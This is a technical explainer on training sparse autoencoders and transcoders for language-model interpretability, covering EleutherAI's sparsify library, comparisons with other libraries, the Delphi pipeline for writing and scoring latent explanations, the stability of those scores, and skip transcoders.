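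MultiTopK training lets users of EleutherAI's 64x SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B choose how many latents to keep. They can also replace the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, so that a complicated token activates more latents than a simple one. Gao and colleagues found that, after ordinary TopK training, a threshold did worse than TopK once the average number of active latents exceeded the training $k$, but after MultiTopK training the two did almost equally well. They tested other models, so users should still measure the fit on Llama.

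### Spreading the work over several GPUs

By default, sparsify puts a copy of every dictionary on every GPU and gives each GPU different text. EleutherAI calls this simple but very inefficient with memory. The alternative, `--distribute_modules`, gives each GPU the dictionaries for different layers. The number of layers must then be a multiple of the number of GPUs.

EleutherAI's example trains an SAE for every even layer of Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, with $k = 192$, and needs at most 48 GB of memory on each. The arithmetic shows why the second method is necessary. A 32x SAE has about 1.07 billion weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, and training also needs a gradient. At four bytes per number, that makes about 17 GB per SAE:

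| | SAEs on each GPU | Memory for SAEs | With Llama 3 8B in 8-bit form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies on every GPU | 16 | 275 GB | 283 GB |
| Different layers on each GPU | 2 | 34 GB | 42 GB |

The 8-bit form stores each of the language model's weights in one byte, which halves the memory they need. It also slightly changes the activations that the SAEs learn from.

Two more settings in the example save memory. One splits each batch in two before it reaches the encoder, because the encoder produces 268 million numbers for a single passage of 2,048 tokens before TopK discards most of them. The other adds up the gradients from eight small batches before each update. If each GPU processes one passage at a time, an update uses $2{,}048 \times 8 \times 8 = 131{,}072$ tokens, the batch size Gao and colleagues used for most of their experiments.

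### Transcoders, fine-tuning and experimental options

The first version of the library was only for SAEs. EleutherAI later added `--transcode` for training transcoders.

Another addition, `--finetune`, starts training from an existing dictionary instead of random weights. EleutherAI's older instructions for sae listed this feature as a to-do. A researcher could use it to adapt a released SAE to a chat-tuned model or a different kind of text, or to continue training the unfinished Llama 3 8B SAEs, though without their optimizer state.

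Some EleutherAI runs used a different optimizer. On the card for a set of skip transcoders for SmolLM2-135M, EleutherAI reports training with signum for 1 billion tokens. Signum keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and uses only its sign:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\text{sign}(m)$$

Every weight moves by the same amount $\eta$, up or down. Signum needs one running average per weight where Adam needs two, so it would save about 4.3 GB of memory for a 32x SAE on Llama 3 8B. The card doesn't compare signum with Adam, so it doesn't show whether signum trains better dictionaries. EleutherAI also normalized the inputs and outputs in this run, and users of the transcoders probably have to do the same.

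EleutherAI's documentation lists `--k_decay_steps` as one of three experimental options. It makes $k$ start high and fall during training. In a later study of skip transcoders for SmolLM2-135M, EleutherAI started $k$ at four times the width of the input, lowered it steadily over the first four-fifths of training and then held it constant. In a 32x dictionary, an eighth of the latents would be active on each token at the start. A higher $k$ gives more latents a training signal early in training, which should leave fewer of them dead.

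GroupMax is an alternative to TopK, but EleutherAI doesn't define it in the documentation. The name suggests it divides the latents into groups and keeps the largest one in each. That would take less computation than searching all the latents for the top $k$, but two strong latents in the same group couldn't both stay active.

End-to-end training substitutes the dictionary's output into the language model, as in the cross-entropy test, and takes the loss from the model's predictions. With the `ce` setting, the loss is the model's cross-entropy on the text. With `kl`, it is the divergence between the original model's predictions $p$ and the new ones $q$:

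$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The choice between cross-entropy and KL divergence matters for interpretability because cross-entropy rewards a dictionary for improving on the original model's predictions, while KL divergence rewards it for reproducing the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Both losses directly target the errors that matter to later layers, but they take more compute than the ordinary reconstruction loss because they require backpropagating through all the layers after the hookpoint.

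The same study tested another experimental design, the product key memory, which is available only in a separate branch of the code. It uses two smaller encoders instead of one encoder row per latent and assigns a latent to each pair of rows, so two sets of 256 rows can serve 65,536 latents. EleutherAI found that these transcoders trained faster for the same number of latents and had slightly better explanation scores. But they needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and the largest ones were slower and less accurate than ordinary transcoders. EleutherAI was unsure whether they were worth using.

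In the first packaged version of sparsify, 0.0.1, EleutherAI listed stored activations and an evaluation based on KL divergence as features planned for "the near future". Both were still listed as planned in version 1.3.0. Users can train a dictionary to lower KL divergence, but they have to write their own code for the planned evaluation.

### TopK compared with an L1 penalty

EleutherAI doesn't plan to support the L1 penalty because it considers TopK a "Pareto improvement", meaning better in some respects and worse in none. The case for this is strong for reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same sparsity, TopK SAEs had lower squared error and did less harm to GPT-2's predictions. Their individual latents also did better at 61 classification tasks, such as recognizing a text's language or sentiment.

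Gao and colleagues also tested how much of the gap came from the L1 penalty shrinking latent values. They kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. On average, these values were larger than the encoder's for the L1 SAEs, but not for the TopK SAEs. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap, so TopK SAEs must also have learned better directions or chosen better latents.

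TopK is not better on every measure. Gated SAEs, which use an L1-type penalty but separate the decision to activate a latent from the choice of its value, were about as good as TopK with 32,768 latents. Gao and colleagues also used simple token patterns to describe latents. The patterns for TopK latents caught over 1.5 times as many of the real activations as those for L1 latents, but they were slightly less precise.

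TopK has a clearer disadvantage in stability. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across runs than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find the one true list of a model's features, but it matters less to someone who only needs a useful description of the activations.

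Newer methods are a bigger challenge to the choice of TopK. Gao and colleagues themselves thought it was probably a mistake to give every token exactly $k$ latents. BatchTopK instead applies the limit to a whole batch. If $k$ is 2 and the batch has two tokens, one token can use a single latent and the other three. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with $k$ at 16, 32 and 64.

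JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary. It learns a threshold for each latent and sets any value below the threshold to zero. Neither JumpReLU nor BatchTopK is clearly better overall. In some of the tests in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better, but JumpReLU did less harm to the larger model's predictions.

SAELens, another open training library, offers all of these methods. Its maintainers label L1, Gated and TopK SAEs as "legacy" in *Training Sparse Autoencoders* and recommend BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most purposes. They think JumpReLU may be the better of the two but is harder to train. These are recommendations rather than test results, but they agree with the published comparisons. EleutherAI had good reason to prefer TopK to the ordinary L1 penalty in 2024, but that comparison no longer justifies choosing TopK for a new SAE in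 2026.

### Choosing between sparsify, SAELens and dictionary_learning

The third main option is dictionary_learning, a library from Samuel Marks and collaborators. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, adapted it for models that process images as well as text. The three libraries differ as follows:

| | sparsify | SAELens | dictionary_learning |
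|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Computed for each batch, never stored | Buffer in memory, with storage on disk as an option | Buffer in memory |
| Main SAE types | TopK, with GroupMax as an experiment | L1, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, matching pursuit | L1, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka |
| Signs of upkeep | Version 1.3.0, from November 2025, still current in 2026 | Guide covers several methods newer than TopK | Researchers still using it in June 2026 |

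Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once, so that the first latents learn general concepts and later ones add detail. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. SAELens' maintainers warn that picking latents this way can make training 10 to 100 times slower.

In the sparsify documentation, EleutherAI contrasts TopK with the L1 penalty that "other libraries" use, but this comparison is out of date because both alternative libraries now support TopK and newer methods. The difference in storage is also smaller than it seems. The sample run in the SAELens guide streams its text and keeps 64 batches of activations in a buffer, so it doesn't need tens of terabytes either.

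The lack of a newer sparsify release may say little about whether the library is maintained, because a small library with few options may not need frequent updates. dictionary_learning has been used recently, but that doesn't prove that anyone is fixing its bugs. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), for example, describes using it for BatchTopK training on Qwen3-8B with 65,536 latents, $k = 80$ and 500 million tokens. It keeps the AuxK loss at the weight of 1/32 that Gao and colleagues recommended.

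SAELens or dictionary_learning is usually the better choice for training a new SAE at one layer because both offer newer methods. Sparsify makes more sense for training TopK dictionaries at many layers of a large model or for fine-tuning one of EleutherAI's releases.

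## How Delphi writes and scores explanations

The latents in a newly trained dictionary are numbered but not labeled, so finding out what each one responds to requires reading the text that activates it. Delphi does this with two language models. The explainer reads passages that activate a latent and writes a sentence describing what they share. The scorer then uses that sentence to predict where the latent is active in other passages.

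Delphi's basic method comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. That method was too expensive for dictionaries with millions of latents, so EleutherAI looked for cheaper ways to test explanations. It started the code repository in June 2024 as sae-auto-interp and later renamed it Delphi, after the Greek temple inscribed "Know Thyself".

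### From activations to an explanation

Paulo and colleagues illustrate the pipeline with a latent for words of return or reversal. It goes through four steps:

1. Delphi runs the language model and the dictionary on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and records where each latent is active. This latent is active on "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", but not on "frozen pizzas, snacks".
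2. Delphi picks 40 active examples and cuts each to 32 tokens. It puts the active tokens between double angle brackets and lists their activation strengths after the example.
3. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, looks for a pattern. Its prompt asks for a short description and includes a few solved cases, such as a latent for common idioms. For this latent it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", adding that they often indicate a return, a reversal or a shift.
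4. The scorer, usually the same model, gets the explanation and five new passages in random order. In the illustration, three are active (about going back, the term "regression", and game species being driven somewhere) and two are inactive (about a baritone and about students entering a school). The answer is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.

In the main experiments, the test for each latent used 100 active and 100 inactive passages. Ten of the active passages came from each tenth of the latent's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

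The explanation in the illustration is probably too broad. "Directional movement or change" also describes a car turning left or a price going up, and nothing suggests the latent responds to those. The scorer can still do well because a passage about a baritone fits neither the broad description nor a more exact one.

The 32-token examples may also be too short to show why a latent is active throughout a long legal document. Paulo and colleagues expected the pipeline to miss such latents and left them for later work, because longer examples would mean showing fewer examples or paying for a stronger explainer. Rare latents also leave little text for writing and testing an explanation. In the Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 latents, about 30% activated no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens.

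Most other settings made little difference. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took much longer and didn't raise the scores. Using a larger explainer raised the median fuzzing score (defined below) from 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.76 with the 70B model, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better, at 0.75. Explanations that a person wrote for 100 latents also scored 0.75.

Delphi version 0.1.3 still used Llama 3.1 70B by default, in a compressed 4-bit form, according to EleutherAI's package page, *Automated Interpretability*. The default text is now a sample from SmolLM2's training data. Users explaining a Pythia or Llama dictionary may therefore want to choose text closer to the dictionary's own training data, although the choice seems to matter little for latents that activate at all. Median detection scores for the Gemma SAE were 0.74 on RedPajama v2 and 0.76 on the Pile.

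### Why the strongest examples give narrow explanations

People who interpret a latent by hand usually start with the passages that activate it most. Paulo and colleagues tested whether an explainer should do the same. They compared examples from the top of the activation range with examples drawn at random from all activations, and with a fixed number from each part of the range:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score | Median embedding score |
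|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Fixed number from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Explanations written from only the strongest examples can be too narrow, as happened with one latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B. Given those examples, the explainer described the latent as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given a random sample, its explanation also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The second explanation makes less sense as a concept but describes the latent better. It scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the first.

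A broad sample can also hide a clear pattern. For a latent in layer 32, the strongest examples led to an explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. The random sample led to a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

On average, sampling examples from the whole activation range raised fuzzing and detection scores by only 0.02 to 0.04, and it lowered the embedding score. Explanations based on the strongest examples were better for rejecting inactive passages but worse for recognising weak activations, a trade-off that the averages don't show. A test that used only strong activations would not have revealed the poorer recognition of weak ones, and would have favoured explanations based on the strongest examples.

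The number of examples mattered about as much. Going from 10 to 40 examples raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, but using 60 gave no further gain.

### Treating an explanation as a yes/no classifier

In simulation, OpenAI's original test, a model predicts how strongly a neuron activates on every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that for the latents of a sparse dictionary, it is enough to predict whether a passage activates the latent, which is a simpler task. A latent is zero on almost every token, so a predictor that gave its average active value wherever the latent is active, and zero elsewhere, would capture most of the variation in its activations.

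A yes/no test also makes it easy to check whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI's July 2024 post introducing the pipeline illustrates this with a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that only mentions "stop" is too broad, and one that only mentions "stop" after "don't" is too narrow.

Some invented numbers show how the choice of inactive passages affects the result. Let the test have 10 active passages, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and 10 inactive ones. In the random set, no inactive passage contains "stop". In the hard set, eight do, in phrases such as "bus stop". If the scorer applies every explanation perfectly, the results are:

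| Explanation | Active passages accepted | Accuracy, random set | Accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 10 of 10 | (10 + 10) / 20 = 100% | (10 + 2) / 20 = 60% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 6 of 10 | (6 + 10) / 20 = 80% | (6 + 10) / 20 = 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10 of 10 | (10 + 10) / 20 = 100% | (10 + 10) / 20 = 100% |

The broad explanation scores as well as the correct one when the inactive passages are chosen at random. Delphi's standard test uses random passages, so its scores mostly measure whether an explanation covers the active passages and are only weak evidence that the explanation is specific.

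EleutherAI found this problem early, in a test for the July 2024 post. It replaced the random inactive passages with ones that strongly activated the ten most similar latents. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on active and inactive passages) fell from over 80% to about chance. The true drop may be smaller, because similar latents are often active on the same text and EleutherAI didn't remove passages that also activated the latent being tested.

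As an optional fix, Delphi can now search for inactive passages close in meaning to the active ones and show some of them to the explainer as counterexamples. Other researchers have started to report both kinds of test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, describes scoring explanations on random inactive passages and again on passages where a latent with a similar decoder direction is active.

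An explanation can also score well on a balanced test but be poor at finding a latent in ordinary text. Suppose an explanation matches 90% of active passages and 10% of inactive ones, for a score of 0.90. If one passage in a hundred activates the latent, then 1,000 passages include 10 active ones and 990 inactive ones. The explanation matches 9 of the active passages and 99 of the inactive ones, so only one in twelve of its matches is active.

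Evidence also suggests that the yes/no approach discards meaningful information. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B five passages that activated the same latent, four strongly and one weakly. The model picked out the weak one up to 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They concluded that most latents can't be both simple on/off signals and limited to one meaning. Passages that activate a latent weakly often differ in kind from those that activate it strongly, but a yes/no score treats them the same.

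### The six scores

Paulo and colleagues introduced five scores and compared them with simulation:

| Score | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (OpenAI, 2023) | Predict the activation on every token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Say whether a passage activates the latent | Accuracy |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens fit the explanation | Accuracy |
| Surprisal | Predict the passage's text, with and without the explanation | AUROC |
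| Embedding | Measure how similar the passage and the explanation are | AUROC |
| Intervention | Guess the explanation from text written with the latent turned up | Gain in log-probability |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen active passage ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, as with accuracy on a balanced test.

Detection and fuzzing are similar, but their scores can differ in useful ways. One Gemma latent had the explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the marked words were verbs such as "is". It scored only 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains such a verb and the explanation doesn't indicate which passages activate the latent. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the opposite pattern, low fuzzing and high detection, suggests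 that the explainer identified the context but missed the exact tokens.

Later versions of fuzzing were easier for the scorer than the first. In July 2024, EleutherAI created incorrect examples by marking the wrong tokens in active passages, and the scorer almost completely failed to spot them. Neuronpedia says the incorrect examples for the fuzzing scores on its site are inactive passages with random tokens marked. The scorer can often reject these passages by their topic alone, so a high score is weaker evidence that the explanation identifies the right tokens.

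Surprisal scoring rests on the idea that a good explanation should make an active passage easier to predict. For a passage $x$, an explanation $z$ and a scorer $\mathcal{M}$, the value of the explanation is

$$V(x) = \log p_{\mathcal{M}}(x \mid z) - \log p_{\mathcal{M}}(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is a stand-in explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". If the real explanation raises a passage's log-probability from −80 to −76, its value for that passage is 4. The surprisal score is the AUROC when $V(x)$ ranks the passages. Embedding scoring ranks them in a simpler way, by the cosine similarity between a vector for the explanation and a vector for each passage. A model with 400 million parameters is enough to produce the vectors.

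Intervention scoring doesn't use the latent's activations as the answer key. The researchers turn the latent up while the model writes, and test whether a scorer can recognise the effect:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{G}_I(x)}\big[\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathcal{G}(x)}\big[\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $g$ is a normal continuation and $i$ is a continuation written during the intervention. The score is the average increase in the explanation's log-probability when the scorer is given $i$ instead of $g$. If the scorer assigns the explanation "reputation" a probability of 0.002 after $g$ and 0.02 after $i$, that pair contributes $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

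A strong enough intervention would make the model repeat the same few words, and anyone could describe that. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, which they define as the average change in the model's next-token predictions:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the normal distribution over next tokens and $p_I$ is the distribution during the intervention.

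### What scoring costs

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to work through every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of testing each explanation on 100 passages at 2024 prices:

| Method | Input tokens per latent | Cost per 100,000 latents, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | About $50, with an embedding model | Not applicable |
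| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide these, so a researcher using such a model has to use the token-by-token form, which costs about 30 times as much as fuzzing or detection.

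Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing the explanations at $200 per million latents, which looks low. Each latent has forty examples of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens, and at the price per token implied by the table, those alone would cost about $440 per million latents. Writing explanations still costs far less than testing them, since fuzzing a million latents would cost $6,760.

The savings made it affordable to work on whole dictionaries. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining the 1.5 million latents of a set of GPT-2 SAEs would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

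### Do the scores agree with people?

A cheap score is useful only if it measures something people care about. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on a total of 700 passages, with at least five passages for each explanation. The scale ran from 1, for an explanation unrelated to the text, to 4, for one that described the activation of the tokens. The table gives the rank correlation between the average rating and each score, along with the scores' rank correlation with simulation in a separate set of 800 explanations:

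| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 1 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Fuzzing and detection can replace simulation for most purposes, since they agree with people about as well and cost much less. The order of the top three methods is less certain. With 81 explanations, fuzzing's correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.79, which includes the figures for simulation and detection.

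The rating scale also measures only how well an explanation fits a passage, so a broad explanation can get a high rating. The ratings therefore can't show whether a score penalizes explanations that would also fit many inactive passages. Failing to penalize such explanations is the main weakness of the random test.

Paulo and Belrose later tried testing latents without explanations. In their intruder test, an evaluator sees five passages and has to find the one that doesn't activate the latent. People were right 65% of the time on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2-135M, where chance is 20%. The rank correlation between people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.85, higher than for any score in the 2024 ratings. The correlations aren't directly comparable, because this time people and the model did the same task, and the people were the researchers. The test is a good way to find out whether a latent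 has any pattern, but it doesn't produce a label.

### Latents known by their effects

Some latents are hard to interpret as descriptions of the text so far, because their role is to influence what the model predicts next. EleutherAI found one in Pythia while explaining a circuit that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The latent was active on various function words and punctuation marks, and Llama failed to identify a pattern in them. But it made "her", "she", "herself" and similar tokens more likely, so the right explanation is that it promotes female pronouns.

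Detection and fuzzing work poorly for scoring an explanation like that, because the scorer would have to work out where Pythia was about to write a female pronoun, which is much harder than recognising a topic.

Paulo and colleagues tested intervention scoring on this problem in Gemma 2 9B, mainly at layer 32. They cut each prompt off at the first token that activated the latent, increased the latent's activation and had the model generate up to eight more tokens. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, was given the tokens that the intervention made more likely on ten other prompts and wrote a short description. One latent made the model produce words about reputation, although its ordinary explanation had a detection score of only 0.6.

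Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, and many latents with poor fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe. Explanations scored higher with their own latents than when shuffled between latents, so the scorer was responding to their content. Effects were clearest in later layers, as expected for latents close to the output. A low fuzzing score therefore doesn't show that a latent is meaningless, especially in later layers. It isn't good evidence of an output latent either, because the correlation is only slight.

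Later work supports describing both a latent's inputs and its outputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that combining the two kinds of description worked best on both input and output tests. *From Input to Output* (2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that writes both kinds and revises them after testing. On 100 latents, its output descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method based on which tokens change in probability.

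### The published explanations

Paulo and colleagues collaborated with Neuronpedia to publish their explanations for three sets of Gemma 2 9B SAEs and EleutherAI's 64x SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama explanations had median scores of 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection for the residual stream, and 0.79 on both for the MLPs, compared with about 0.51 for a randomly chosen explanation.

Visitors to Neuronpedia can search the explanations for a concept, or open a latent by number and compare its explanation with the text that activates it. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page lists the EleutherAI set as "Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B". The site also has explanations from other methods, so a label there may not come from Delphi. One of Neuronpedia's newer methods produces labels that start with "Say", which suits latents that promote a particular word. Neuronpedia introduced this method on its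 blog, *The Residual Stream*, to fix problems with its previous one.

### How stable the scores are

By 2026, researchers were using these scores to compare dictionaries as well as to filter explanations. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether they are steady enough for that. They scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the process at a time, and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means that each latent keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the scores are mostly noise. For an SAE on Pythia-160M, the results were:

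| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Random choice of active examples | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Fuzzing scores agreed best with human judgments in 2024, but van der Ben and colleagues found that just rewording an explanation often changed its score, and they advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Detection scores were the most stable overall, but the ten latents they ranked highest could still change almost completely with a new random sample.

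These figures may be worse than what Delphi users would get. Each text source had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, about a thirtieth of the text Delphi normally uses, and small samples make scores noisy. Averages over many latents were much steadier than individual scores, with the mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text sources. It therefore seems reasonable to use the scores to describe a whole dictionary, provided the settings stay fixed, but not to pick its ten most interpretable latents from a single run.

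*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports a flaw in how Delphi builds its fuzzing test. The code always marks a token at one particular position in inactive passages, but rarely marks that position in active ones. A rule that checks only that position, without using the explanation, gets a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Chen also found that 10 of the 50 test passages for each latent had already appeared in the explainer's prompt.

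Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs have a similar problem. Its active passages are usually centred on the strongest activation, so a rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked scored 0.979 on 500 GPT-2 latents. The language models that did the real scoring got 0.838. (The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code.)

This doesn't show that the scoring models used the pattern. They aren't told about it, and in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, they seldom gave that answer. Chen also found no proof that the flaw changes which latents rank highest. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is less impressive when a rule with no access to the explanation can get 0.98. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's result next to every score, and marking tokens in inactive passages in the same pattern as in active ones.

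### Better explainers, or better tests?

Newer methods mostly replace Delphi's single prompt with an agent that can run experiments. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne first read Delphi's explanations for 50 latents in a Gemma 2 2B SAE and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the latent was about the output, three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong. One of the wrong explanations described a latent for tokens ending in "u" as a detector of short substrings.

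They then built an agent that could write its own test sentences, look up which tokens a latent promotes and increase the latent's activation. On 27 latents, the agent's explanations averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, slightly below the 83.8% for Delphi's. Explanations by human experts, who could run the same kinds of experiment, averaged 67.6%.

The experts' explanations were more complete than Delphi's but scored lower because they were harder for the scorer to apply. For one latent, Delphi's explanation was just the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. An expert noticed that the latent is also active on "thus far" and "to date", and wrote a longer explanation that specified the exact words. It scored 59%. In the 2024 study, by contrast, human explanations scored about the same as Llama's. The difference probably comes from the qualifications that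 the later experts added after looking at weak activations.

The agent also learned little from its extra tools because the scoring did not reward using them. It rarely amplified latents to see their effects, and in one run it tried 45 rephrasings of an explanation to gain two percentage points. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, while fuzzing and detection together cost just over one cent with Llama 70B in 2024.

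Some other agents have done better on their own tests. *SAGE* (2025) describes one that uses GPT-5 to propose several explanations and test them. DAFI scored 91.4% on describing inputs, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead trains a model to write explanations, starting from Neuronpedia's existing ones. These results can't be compared directly with Delphi's scores because each comes from a different test.

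Natural language autoencoders use one model to turn an activation vector into English and a second to try to rebuild the vector from the text, without a dictionary of latents. *Some observations about NLA explanations* applies this method to Gemma 3 12B. The text can describe everything in an activation at once, but it doesn't give researchers a fixed set of latents to count, compare or turn off one at a time.

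Kim and colleagues' DECODE system brings back human judgement, but only for some cases. It collects explanations from three models for each of 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 9B, scores them with Delphi's detection, fuzzing and embedding methods, and selects the cases most worth checking by hand. A person decides whether the explainer missed a pattern or the latent has none, and a classifier extends those decisions to the rest. The distinction matters because a new prompt can fix a bad explanation, while a latent with no pattern calls for a better dictionary.

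## Skip transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders

In January 2025, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used Delphi to compare SAEs with transcoders trained on the same models and found that transcoder latents were significantly easier to explain. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path that improves reconstruction and leaves the explanation scores about the same. The claim in their title, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, is fairly well supported for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but there is much less evidence for SAEs trained elsewhere in the model.

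### Why add a linear path?

The skip transcoder is

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

where $x$ is the MLP's input, $W_1$ is the encoder and $W_2$ is the decoder. The new term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, contributes to the output on every token, and neither TopK nor any penalty limits its size. Both $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero, and $b_2$ starts at the average MLP output.

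The reason for the extra path is a limit on what $k$ latents can do. Suppose a set $S$ of $k$ latents is active. The sparse part of the transcoder then reduces to

$$W_2^{S}\,(W_1^{S}x + b_1^{S})$$

where $W_1^S$ has only $k$ rows and $W_2^S$ has only $k$ columns. As long as the same latents stay active, this is a linear map of rank at most $k$ plus a constant, which means that its output can vary in at most $k$ independent directions. With $k = 32$ in Pythia 160M, that is 32 directions out of 768. An ordinary MLP has no such limit. The skip path removes it from the transcoder too, because the combined map $W_2^S W_1^S + W_{\text{skip}}$ can have the full rank of 768.

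Suppose an MLP halves its two-number input and adds $(0, 3)$ when the text is French. For the input $(4, 2)$ in a French text, it outputs $(2, 1) + (0, 3) = (2, 4)$. A plain transcoder with $k = 1$ and no offset can output only a multiple of one latent's direction. If that latent detects French and its direction is $(0, 1)$, the best possible output is $(0, 4)$, with a squared error of 4. A skip transcoder can use $W_{\text{skip}}$ to halve the input and the French latent to add $(0, 3)$, with no error.

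The skip path adds few weights to a transcoder. In Pythia 160M, the skip matrix has $768 \times 768 = 589{,}824$ weights, which adds 1.2% to the about 50.3 million in the encoder and decoder of a transcoder with 32,768 latents. The percentage depends only on the expansion factor, and is 1.6% for a 32x transcoder.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose proposed the rank limit as a likely explanation for the errors but didn't prove it. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, likewise argue that any sparse replacement for an MLP with only $k$ active units confines each output to a $k$-dimensional subspace. The limit matters most when $k$ is small, which researchers prefer for interpretability.

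### Results on Pythia 160M

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained dictionaries on MLPs in Pythia 160M, Pythia 410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, using about 8 billion tokens and values of $k$ from 32 to 128. They trained the SAEs on MLP outputs, so all the dictionaries had the same target and their errors are directly comparable. They used Delphi to explain and score about 500 latents from each dictionary.

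For Pythia 160M with $k = 32$, the results were:

| Dictionary | Fuzzing score | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 74.6% | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 85.4% | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 0.73% |

The scorer's error rate fell by almost half, from 25.4% with the SAE to 13.6% with the skip transcoder. This gap is too large to come from the choice of latents. If the scores of individual latents had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 500 of them would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The one-point difference between the two transcoders could easily be chance.

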